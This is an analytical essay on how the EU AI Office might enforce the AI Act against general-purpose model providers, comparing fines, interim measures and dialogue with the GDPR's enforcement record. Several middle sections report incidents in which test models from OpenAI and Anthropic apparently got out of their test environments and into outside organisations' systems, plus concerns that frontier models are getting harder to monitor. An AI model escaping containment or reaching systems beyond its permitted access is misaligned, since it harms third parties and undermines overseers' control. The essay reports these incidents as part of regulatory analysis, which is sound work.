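The possibility of irreversible harm is a reason not to rely on fines at all. If a breach risks €20 billion of damage and the chance of a fine is 20%, the fine would have to be €100 billion for the company to bear the full expected cost, but the maximum in the example is €1.5 billion. A fine also comes years after the damage, and in the worst cases there may be no company left to pay it.

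In urgent cases, interim measures are a better tool than a fine because they can prevent the harm, which a fine can't. The Commission's procedural rules let it order them before it opens formal proceedings if there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, a drastic step that is politically at least as risky as a fine.

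### Small, quick fines for procedural breaches

A third strategy is to discuss the difficult technical questions with companies but fine them quickly for refusing to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website on the AI Act, separates the Act's substantive duties, such as assessing risks, from its procedural ones. The procedural duties include answering requests, giving access to models, and notifying the Commission within two weeks once a model passes, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Most providers from outside the EU also have to appoint a representative there. The institute thinks the power to fine very probably covers all of these duties.

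Failure to answer a request for information is easy to prove. Article 91 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission's request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A court can check whether the company answered by then without deciding whether an evaluation was state of the art. A fine for not answering should also be easier to defend politically, since a company that hides documents from a regulator gets less sympathy than one that has misread an unclear rule.

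The evidence that small fines work is thin, however. Shimshack and Ward left out penalties for paperwork and reporting errors, so their results on paper mills don't show whether fines for such errors work. A fine of €5 million would cost the company in the example less than an hour's sales. It would work only as a signal, and a company with something serious to hide would gladly pay it.

Other EU laws deal with this through periodic penalties, which grow every day until the company complies. Article 76 of the Digital Services Act, in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission charge a large platform up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it withholds information the Commission has ordered it to supply. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is about €6.8 million a day. The Digital Markets Act has the same tool.

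The AI Act does not give the Commission the power to impose periodic penalty payments on GPAI providers. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in the sentence on how to set the amount, but authorises only fines. The procedural rules of July 2026 mention these payments several times in their articles on time limits but never authorise them. The phrase in Article 101 looks like a leftover from drafting, and a court would be unlikely to infer a power to punish from it.

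The Commission has partial substitutes. It can fine a company up to the full 3% for a refusal, whereas the Digital Services Act caps national authorities' fines for the same failure at 1%, according to Prighter. It must also consider how long the breach lasted, so a longer refusal can lead to a larger fine. It could probably send a new request and fine the company again for refusing that one.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without risking a fine, but it risks one if it refuses after the Commission has issued a formal decision. Although Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, a provider that ignored a request could argue that the title protects it from a fine.

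If a provider offers commitments during dialogue to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, and it can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks them. Each commitment replaces a vague duty with a specific promise, so a later fine would be easier to justify. But if a provider answers every request on time and offers modest commitments, the AI Office will have no procedural breach to punish and will still have to decide whether to contest the quality of the provider's safety work.

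## What the AI Office has done since August 2026

By 6 December 2026 the AI Office had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, but it had opened no formal proceedings and fined nobody. According to press reports, the first proceedings are likely to open in December or January, against OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model still in testing, and the outcome may depend on the answer.

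### The legal steps

Four articles of the Act contain the Commission's main powers over providers of GPAI models.

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To assess compliance, or after a justified request from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
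| 93 | Request compliance measures, risk mitigation, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the provider | For an intentional or negligent breach, after a hearing |

Before using Articles 91 to 93, the AI Office may invite the provider to a "structured dialogue", but the provider can't insist on one. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, an invitation restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, as a request for information does, so inviting the provider doesn't reduce the time the Office has to impose one.

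Evaluation is the most intrusive way of gathering evidence. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before evaluating a model. The Commission can then demand the model's weights, access to the machines that run it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off its logging, so that the provider can't see which tests the evaluators run. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

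The Commission needs to open formal proceedings only to impose a fine. In principle, it could order a model off the market without them, or open them after one round of questions without evaluating anything.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that providers comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and here the text adds no further condition. The list omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties of frontier model providers. So if the Office thinks a company's risk assessment is poor, it can't simply order a better one. It has to evaluate the model, persuade the company to offer commitments, fine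 it, or request that the model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for that last step.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, refusing to answer a request carries the same maximum fine as any other breach. Christoph's lower figure of 1% or €7.5 million appears to come from the wrong article. It matches the fine in Article 99 for companies that give misleading information to national authorities.

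A provider that ignores a "simple" request for information can probably still be fined, because Article 101 explicitly lists failure to comply. The provider could argue otherwise, partly on the basis of Article 91. The European Commission's text of that article requires a request to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but does not mention fines for giving no answer.

### The stated approach

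Before its powers took effect, the European Commission wrote that in one important way "nothing changes in August", as the AI Office would continue its technical compliance dialogues and, if anything, intensify them. Soares reported in July that a Commission official had also promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had sounded firmer. Agence Europe quoted her as saying that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory" from August. The two messages are compatible, since the enforcement pyramid also starts with persuasion and keeps compulsion in reserve.

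The Commission promised more trust to signatories of the Code of Practice. According to EUbusiness, the Office planned to work closely with providers in the first year, "in particular" with those that adhered to the Code. Kroet reported that the Commission said in 2025 that signatories count as compliant, although they still have to meet the Act's requirements.

### The year of dialogue

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach during the grace year as "very cooperative".

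Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that, in the year before its enforcement powers began, the Commission planned to rely on "qualified alerts", formal warnings from the Scientific Panel about systemic risks. But the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel probably gave the Office little warning during that year, so supervision depended largely on what companies chose to disclose.

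In May 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Office could not penalise the omission at the time. OpenAI did tell the Office about a more serious incident in July.

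When its powers began, the Office opened a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. It also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The channels could matter as much as the legal powers, because they give the Office information that does not come from the provider.

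### The first requests for information

Sources give different dates for the first formal requests. Mätzler dates them to 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported them on 26 August, citing a Commission spokesman. According to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission announced them on 1 September. These dates are consistent if the Office sent the requests on 24 August and discussed them publicly over the following week.

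The Commission puts the number of recipients at more than 30 companies, in the United States, Europe and Asia, but did not name them. The current list of Code signatories has 21 names, so at least ten of the recipients are not on it.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions to providers were mostly about safety and copyright. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen gave the Scientific Panel more detail on 9 October. The questions covered external evaluation, monitoring of models in use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission separately approached providers that had not published the required training data summary.

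The requests look more like a survey than an escalation. The Commission had said its formal powers were for cases where dialogue was not enough, and dialogue with more than 30 companies can't have failed by the third week of August. The requests still change the relationship, because a company can now be fined for an answer that would have had no consequences in July. Mätzler takes them as a sign that the Office expects companies to have used the grace year to prepare their documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code or find another way to comply.

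### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had got into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

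The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk summarises. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on the loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the Commission.

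Effects in the EU matter legally because the Act defines a systemic risk by its effect on the EU market. The November open letter to EU leaders refers to attacks on European IT systems, but the Commission was still asking both companies where the EU had been affected.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Some headlines had described the Commission as investigating the companies since October, which is fair in the everyday sense, but it had not taken the legal step that can lead to a fine. Taking that step would not be a finding against them. The Commission can close proceedings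 if it finds no grounds for a fine, and reopen them if it relied on misleading information or if the risks change significantly.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code and made their incidents public. The first providers to face individual questions are thus ones the Commission had promised more trust, and their own disclosures helped expose them. Other providers might conclude that it is safer to disclose less. The Office could reduce that risk by treating unreported incidents more severely than reported ones, and OpenAI's missing report from May gives it an obvious opportunity to do so. The reported follow-up questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google disclosed a similar incident in September and Borak also mentions incidents at Meta, which has not signed the Code.

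Signing the Code could also make a case easier to bring. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping their commitments under it. Signatories promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Those promises are more specific than Article 55.

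### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service (*Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). The definition of a GPAI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release (*Article 3 Definitions*). Article 2(6) exempts models that exist only for scientific research.

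Both July incidents happened during tests. OpenAI's own technical report found that a research model the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident (Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). A company in that position can argue that the Act did not apply to the test because the model was never on the market, and that the AI Office therefore has nothing to enforce.

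The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The duty to notify the Commission supports this reading, because providers must give notice while they are still developing a model, which would make little sense if the Act applied only from release. But a company can reply that these early duties exist to prepare for a release, and so don't apply to a model it never intends to release.

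Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, takes a position between the two, arguing that Article 2(8) covers only the period before any deployment, internal or external. On this reading, the exemption ends once a company's staff use a model for real work, even if no customer has seen it. Apollo Research concedes that some uncertainty remains for GPAI models. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models in testing. He described the Act as product legislation whose concepts, such as placing on the market, fit badly when an unreleased model affects somebody else's systems.

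The Commission's chances therefore depend on what stage a model had reached at the time of the test:

- If the model was already on the market, Article 2(8) no longer protects testing on it.
- If the company was using the model internally but had not released it, the Commission needs a court to accept something like Apollo Research's reading.
- If the company had only ever tested the model, the exemption fits best, and the Commission has to rely on its view that the duties cover the whole lifecycle.

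More than one of these may apply to the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI attributed it to more than one model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the incident, but that the reporting duty may not cover similar future incidents. If they are right, whether the Act covers a testing accident depends on details that the provider partly controls, such as which model it tests.

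People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would shift attention from the model getting out to the company's precautions beforehand. It would also help the Commission meet the requirement to prove intent or negligence, because a company may have been careless even if it did not want the accident.

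### Why a contested first case matters

If the Commission fined a company and lost in court because it had misjudged the facts, it could bring a better case next time. Losing on the research exemption would do more damage, because it would put pre-release testing outside the Act for every provider, and dangerous behaviour in a new model may first appear during that testing. The AI Office's own enforcement would then have narrowed the law without any vote by legislators.

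The Commission has made losing in court more politically damaging. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a pause in frontier development, von der Leyen said she would bring leading labs together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. A Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" and did not need new safeguards. If a court then ruled that the Act did not cover the summer's incidents, legislators might close the gap, but they would have to reopen the Act, and its opponents would also propose amendments.

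A win would be correspondingly more valuable. It would confirm that frontier model providers have duties for models they keep in-house, where the Act's reach is most doubtful, and it would remove an objection that companies could raise in later cases.

The Commission could avoid the dispute, for example by fining a company for an incomplete or misleading reply to its questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell GPAI models in the EU, so they are providers whatever the status of the model in the test, and the Commission can ask for any information it needs to assess their compliance. Such a fine would probably stand even if the incident turned out to be exempt, but it would not settle whether the company had done enough to contain its models.

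Missing training-data summaries would make an even simpler first case, because the duty applies to models already on the market and anyone can check whether a summary exists. A fine would show that the Office is willing to punish, but it would do little for people who worry about models breaking into other organisations' systems.

If both sides want to avoid court, binding commitments are the most likely outcome. A company could promise, for example, to restrict its models' internet access during certain tests, a measure that Pandit thinks regulators could require. The Commission could then make the promise binding and close the matter. This would spare the company a fine and the Commission a ruling, but the next provider could raise the same objection about testing.

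An order to withdraw a model would be a poor response to these incidents. Pandit points out that a provider can say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. A model that was never on sale in the EU also can't be taken off the market there.

### How far the record fits persuasion first

The Office's actions so far fit the persuasion-first model fairly well. It held dialogues for a year, accepted voluntary documents after the July incidents, and sent formal questions when it found the documents insufficient. If proceedings open in December or January, about five or six months will have passed since the incidents, and the companies will have had several chances to cooperate.

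Some of the fit comes from the law rather than the Office's choices. The Act ruled out fines until August 2026, and the Commission can't fine anyone without evidence of a breach, preliminary findings and a hearing. A regulator that wanted a large fine as soon as possible would also have spent the autumn collecting evidence, so four months of requests for information are weak evidence about strategy. The stated preference for dialogue and the decision to start with voluntary documents are better evidence, because the Office could have sent OpenAI and Anthropic individual formal requests in August without waiting for their cooperation to fall short.

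In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, a regulator moves up the pyramid because a company has taken advantage of its trust. The AI Office escalated for different reasons. It sent the August requests to companies regardless of how they had behaved, and the October requests followed serious incidents as well as inadequate answers. That may be the right way to supervise a dangerous technology, but it means a cooperative company can't count on gentle treatment, which weakens its reason to cooperate.

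The Office has also escalated mostly in private. The Commission did not name the companies it wrote to in August, and much of what is known about the October questions comes from journalists. Other providers can see that OpenAI and Anthropic are under pressure, but they can't see which answers the Office found inadequate, so they learn little about what would satisfy it.

The AI Office has not yet used any power stronger than a request for information. This may be deliberate restraint, but an Office with few staff, or a Commission worried about American retaliation, would also have sent questions and postponed the harder steps. Campaigners who want the Office to move faster suspect an explanation of this kind. Providers have to guess the reason when they decide how seriously to take the next request.

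## The GDPR record: a slow start, then very large fines

The AI Office has had its powers for four months, which is too short a time to see how enforcement affects a law. Europe's data protection authorities have had theirs since 25 May 2018, when the GDPR, which governs how organisations collect and use personal data, began to apply. Under the same text, some authorities fined early and others preferred dialogue, so the GDPR is a rough test of the two strategies, though the companies and the politics also differed.

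### Who enforces the GDPR

Every EU country has a data protection authority, as do Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. When a company handles data across borders, the authority in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead under the one-stop-shop arrangement. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object with reasons. If they object, it either revises the draft or refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities sit. The Board's decision binds the lead authority. In an emergency, any authority can act alone on its territory for up to three months, according to the Board's annual report, EDPB (2026).

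Most large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, partly because of Ireland's low corporate tax, and Amazon chose Luxembourg. The Irish and Luxembourg authorities therefore became their lead regulators. Eight companies, including Meta, Google, Apple and Microsoft, accounted for 87% of the cross-border complaints that reached Ireland, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties report *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023). Frontier model providers can't choose their regulator in this way, because the AI Office supervises all of them wherever they set up.

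The other authorities pushed up some of the largest Irish fines. In the WhatsApp case of 2021, Ireland proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and the final amount was €225 million after the Board told it to reconsider. In the case that led to Meta's record €1.2 billion fine, Ireland had planned no fine, only an order to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States. The ICCL calculated that the Board had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in European cases, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*. That percentage comes from a small number of cases, since the Board had adopted only 11 binding decisions across all countries by December 2023 (EDPB 2023).

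The Board adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025. It sees this as progress towards consensus, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, but there would also have been none if the other authorities had stopped objecting. Its next binding decision, in 2026, overturned the Belgian authority's dismissal of a complaint about a cookie banner, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*.

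### Fines from 2018 to 2026

In the GDPR's first nine months, authorities in 11 countries imposed a little over €56 million in fines, according to Netwrix's *GDPR Fines Issued So Far*. Of that, €50 million came from a single fine that the French authority, the CNIL, imposed on Google in January 2019 over the way it obtained consent for personalised advertising. The CNIL could act because Google had no lead authority, as its Irish office did not yet make the decisions about this data. Google transferred that responsibility to Ireland the same month, and later GDPR complaints against it went to Dublin.

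The law firm DLA Piper adds up publicly reported fines every January, including those in the UK.

| Period | Total fines |
|---|---|
| May 2018 to January 2020 | €114 million |
| Year to January 2021 | €159 million |
| Year to January 2022 | €1.1 billion |
| Year to January 2023 | €1.6 billion |
| Year to January 2024 | €1.8 billion |
| Year to January 2025 | €1.2 billion |
| Year to January 2026 | €1.2 billion |

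Cumulative GDPR fines were €5.88 billion in the 2025 edition of DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* and €7.1 billion in the 2026 edition. The totals grew unevenly because a few decisions dominate them. The €1.2 billion fine on Meta made up two-thirds of the peak year's total, and nine of the ten largest fines up to January 2026 were against big technology companies.

| Date | Company | Authority | Fine | Subject |
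|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Google | France | €50 million | Consent to personalised advertising |
| July 2021 | Amazon | Luxembourg | €746 million | Targeted advertising |
| September 2021 | WhatsApp (Meta) | Ireland | €225 million | Information for users |
| September 2022 | Instagram (Meta) | Ireland | €405 million | Children's data |
| January 2023 | Facebook and Instagram (Meta) | Ireland | €390 million | Legal basis for advertising |
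| May 2023 | Meta | Ireland | €1.2 billion | Transfers to the United States |
| September 2023 | TikTok | Ireland | €345 million | Children's data |
| August 2024 | Uber | Netherlands | €290 million | Transfers to the United States |
| October 2024 | LinkedIn | Ireland | €310 million | Targeted advertising |
| April 2025 | TikTok | Ireland | €530 million | Transfers to China |
| September 2026 | Google | Ireland | €403 million | Location data |

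These are the amounts the authorities announced. Several companies have appealed, and a court has since annulled Amazon's fine on procedural grounds, according to Secure Privacy's *GDPR enforcement heat map Q2 2026*. By September 2026, Ireland alone had announced about €4.5 billion in fines, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

The Board's official figures for 2025 add up to 2,161 fines worth €1.16 billion, most of them small fines that never make the news. Ireland and France imposed 88 of the fines, about 4%, but those made up 88% of the money. Slovakia imposed 542, at an average of less than €900. Most of the French total comes from two cookie decisions, against Google and the clothing retailer Shein, that strictly fall under a different privacy law. Public trackers miss most of the small fines. The well-known tracker run by the law firm CMS had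 recorded 2,685 fines by March 2026, only 440 more than a year earlier.

Few GDPR cases end in a fine. From 2018 to 2023, an average of 1.3% did, according to noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*, which draws on the Board's statistics. noyb is the campaign group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, and it files many of the complaints itself. Slovakia had the highest share at 6.84%, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19% and Cyprus at 3.12%, according to PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities*. The Irish authority closed 11,734 cases in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*, and the Board's table lists four Irish fines that year.

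Many cases are small disputes that a company can settle by answering a letter, so a low share does not prove that an authority is lenient. How they are settled matters more. The ICCL found that Ireland closed 83% of its cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution", in which the company satisfies the person who complained and the authority makes no finding. The Board's guidelines advise against this for repeat offenders and for problems likely to affect many people.

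### The same complaint in Paris and Dublin

On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb filed four complaints alleging that Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp had forced users to accept new privacy terms. The Google complaint went to France and the other three ended up in Ireland. France fined Google within eight months. Ireland took more than four and a half years, and fined Meta only after the European Data Protection Board had overturned its draft decisions. Because the four complaints were filed together and made similar claims, comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the regulator.

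The French fine was early and large for its time, but the CNIL kept pursuing Google under the separate rules on cookies, which have no lead authority and so let France act alone. It fined Google €100 million in December 2020. A year later it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their sites made it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. It also gave both companies three months to fix this, after which they would owe €100,000 for every day of delay. Google introduced a button to reject all cookies in Europe in April 2022, and Facebook changed its banner too. The order required one specific change and set a daily penalty for delay, which probably mattered more than the size of the fines. In September 2025, the CNIL fined Google another €325 million, partly over cookies the company set when people created accounts.

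Meta responded to the Irish decisions of January 2023 by changing its legal argument. It had claimed that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for advertising, and in April 2023 it began to rely on its "legitimate interest" instead. Users saw little difference. That July, ten days after the EU's Court of Justice rejected the new argument, the Norwegian authority used the emergency procedure to ban the practice in Norway, with a penalty of about €90,000 a day. The Board extended the ban to the rest of the European Economic Area in October, and in November Meta began asking users either to consent or to pay for a version without advertising. Because of the court ruling, this change can't be attributed to the ban alone. Still, Meta changed what it offered users within months of a small authority imposing a modest daily penalty, whereas its main response to the €390 million fine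 had been a new legal argument.

### What dialogue achieved

The Irish authority also changed companies' conduct without fining them, mostly just before they launched something:

- Facebook postponed its dating service in Europe in February 2020, after the authority complained of late notice and inspected the company's Dublin office. The service arrived that October.
- Google delayed its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023 and released it a month later with more information and controls for users.
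- Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, and its AI assistant did not reach the EU until March 2025.
- X agreed in August 2024 to stop training its chatbot Grok on some European users' posts, after the authority went to the Irish High Court.

Italy's data protection authority went further with OpenAI, ordering it in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. The authority did not fine OpenAI until December 2024.

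These cases support the argument that delay harms a technology company more than a fine does. They also suggest that regulators have an option besides persuasion and early fines, because the fastest changes came from threatened or actual restrictions on a product. The AI Office has comparable powers, but a delayed launch hurts the regulator politically in a way that a fine does not, because users notice that a product is missing and companies blame the regulator. Meta called the 2024 pause a step backwards for European innovation.

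According to CMS, some authorities, such as Sweden's, tend to consult, reprimand or warn before they fine, while others fine directly. Sweden imposed three fines in 2025, totalling €23,350, while Spain imposed 324, averaging about €140,000. The UK kept a nearly identical law after it left the EU, but its regulator has imposed only £65 million in fines since 2018, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*. Nobody has measured whether these differences in enforcement affect how companies in the three countries treat data.

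France has also adopted something like the strategy of small, quick fines. Since 2022 the CNIL has used a simplified procedure for legally straightforward cases, with fines capped at €20,000. It counted 38 new sanctions under this procedure between June and late 2026.

### Repeat fines and repeat breaches

Meta's repeated GDPR fines are weak evidence that fines don't work, though critics often cite them as proof. Many of the decisions concern conduct from the GDPR's first two or three years, before any authority had fined Meta heavily.

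The Google decision of September 2026 is an extreme example of slow enforcement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened the inquiry in February 2020 and examined conduct from May 2018 to that month (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The fine came more than six years after the last conduct it punished, and Google had already changed several of the practices by then, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The fine may still deter others, but it can't have caused Google's earlier changes, though pressure from the inquiry may have prompted them.

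Google's three French cookie fines are better evidence of repeat breaches, because the later ones came after Google had already been punished. TikTok may be another example. During the Irish authority's inquiry into its data transfers, TikTok said that it did not store Europeans' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it admitted that it had found some there, and the authority opened a new inquiry that July.

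The largest GDPR fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in May 2023, may have changed the least. Ireland also ordered Meta to stop transferring Europeans' data to the United States within five months, but seven weeks later the European Commission adopted a new agreement on data transfers, and Meta could carry on. Ireland had fined Meta over a conflict between American surveillance law and European privacy law that the company could not resolve, and politicians then settled it without the regulator. A provider that broke the AI Act through its own poor testing would not have that excuse.

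A cooperative company can do better. The German regulator fined the phone operator Vodafone a total of €45 million. Vodafone worked with the regulator, improved its processes and paid, as Privacy Laws & Business notes. But Vodafone could fix its breach, weak checks on partner agencies and customers' identities, at moderate cost, whereas Meta's advertising cases threatened its main source of income. This may explain the difference in the companies' behaviour more than the regulators' conduct does.

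### Studies of compliance

Much of the early compliance came before any fine. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of them for visitors from the EU. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, the category regulators watched most closely. Companies seem to have prepared for strict enforcement and relaxed when it did not come, as Scholz's repeated game would predict.

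*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes a similar pattern. One study of 6,579 popular websites across the EU found that the share with a privacy policy rose to 84.5% but abruptly stopped rising once the GDPR took effect. It also found consent notices on 62.1% of the sites, 16% more than in January 2018. Another study found that only 4% of the companies involved in third-party tracking had a sufficient legal basis for it. Companies therefore adopted the visible signs of compliance much faster than they met the law's substantive requirements.

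*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) covers a longer period, following banners in 30 countries from 2018 to 2024. The banners became more privacy-friendly over time, and the study found that authorities' guidance and enforcement played a pivotal part. Its researchers had expected the specialist companies that sell ready-made banners to drive the improvement, but found that the 18 they examined contributed little and that website owners made most of the changes. Because the study credits guidance and enforcement together, it supports explaining a rule and then enforcing it, but does not show what fines alone would have done.

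In a review of the economic research, Garrett Johnson (2024) reports that several researchers found the GDPR's effects differed between countries according to how strict companies thought the national regulator was. This is probably the best evidence that enforcement style matters, because the law's text is the same in each country. But perceived strictness may not match actual enforcement, and countries with strict regulators may also have customers who care more about privacy.

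Frailey (2024), in *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, compared the data on sale in illicit markets before and after the GDPR, using data the law did not cover as the baseline. He attributes a 60% reduction to the GDPR. The estimate covers the whole law, including its security duties and the obligation to report breaches, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fines.

None of these studies follows fined companies and their unfined rivals over time, as Shimshack and Ward did with paper mills. noyb reports that data protection professionals consider fines the most effective way of ensuring compliance. These professionals see companies' decisions from the inside, so their view is some evidence, but larger fines also strengthen their own position in the company.

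### The rule to speed up cross-border cases

Enforcement was slow outside Ireland too. Norway took from 2020 to October 2026 to fine the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million (EDPB, *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000*). But the most important cases were in Dublin. Ireland began an inquiry into Tinder's owner in January 2020. Almost seven years later, it fined the company €11 million because the app's tool for downloading personal data left some of it out (Rijo, 2026, *Ireland's DPC fines Tinder operator €11m over incomplete data downloads*). None of the three commissioners who signed that decision was in office when the inquiry began.

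Campaigners had complained about delays for years, and the authorities themselves asked the Commission to harmonise their procedures. The Commission proposed a procedural regulation in July 2023, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in November 2025. It sets common standards for deciding which complaints are admissible and gives both sides a right to be heard. The lead authority must share a summary of the main issues early, so that the others can object before it settles on a draft decision. It normally has 15 months to produce that draft, and up to 12 more in complex cases. With the 27-month maximum, the Google inquiry opened in February 2020 would have reached a draft by May 2022.

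The new rules apply only from April 2027, and the Board is still preparing for them. The deadline covers only the draft decision, so objections, dispute settlement and appeals can still add years. It also doesn't give the authorities more investigators. Still, legislators responded to disappointing enforcement by strengthening the procedure, whereas opponents of a law usually want delay to weaken it.

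### The four tests applied to the GDPR

The GDPR has been in force for more than eight years, and its core duties did not change during the years of the largest fines. The pressure to amend it came later. In May 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt companies with fewer than 750 staff from keeping records of how they use data, unless the use is likely to create a high risk, and in November the Digital Omnibus proposed broader changes. The record-keeping proposal helps companies that were not subject to the billion-euro decisions, so it is hard to attribute to large fines.

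The GDPR also has legal protection that the AI Act lacks. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the protection of personal data and requires an independent authority to supervise it. Legislators can loosen the GDPR, but they can't abolish the right to data protection without changing the Charter. No such provision covers the evaluation of AI models, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent authority. The GDPR's survival is therefore weak evidence that the AI Act would withstand similar fines equally well.

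**Scope.** The law still covers the same organisations and the same data. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* reports that the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned in February 2026 that the Omnibus would narrow the scope of data protection. Scope is the test the GDPR is most at risk of failing.

The combined budget of the data protection authorities exceeded €320 million in 2022, twice the 2016 figure, according to Agence Europe. Their workload has grown too. Ireland's authority received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45% in a year, and closed about 4,400 fewer than it received.

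Regulators used their GDPR powers least effectively in the law's first three years, when fines were small and cases against the largest companies waited in the Irish queue. Enforcement has been much better since 2021, though results depend heavily on the country and on the Board's willingness to overrule the lead authority. noyb argued after five years that authorities and courts were resisting a law with strong political backing, and that nearly every member state had enforcement problems. The law's text was safe throughout that period, but many people waited years for an answer to their complaints.

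## What happens to large fines after they are announced

The GDPR totals count each fine when an authority announces it. After that, the regulator can lower the fine, a court can annul it, or an appeal can delay payment for years. At least one of these has happened to most of the largest GDPR fines.

### Cuts before the final decision

In July 2019 the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million and the hotel company Marriott £99 million over data breaches. In October 2020 it fined them £20 million and £18.4 million, 89% and 81% less. The ICO made these reductions without a court's involvement. It had based its first figures partly on an unpublished internal scale tied to turnover, which it dropped after the companies objected. For British Airways it then started from £30 million and took off 20% for the airline's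 efforts to limit the harm and another £4 million because of the pandemic. Neither company appealed.

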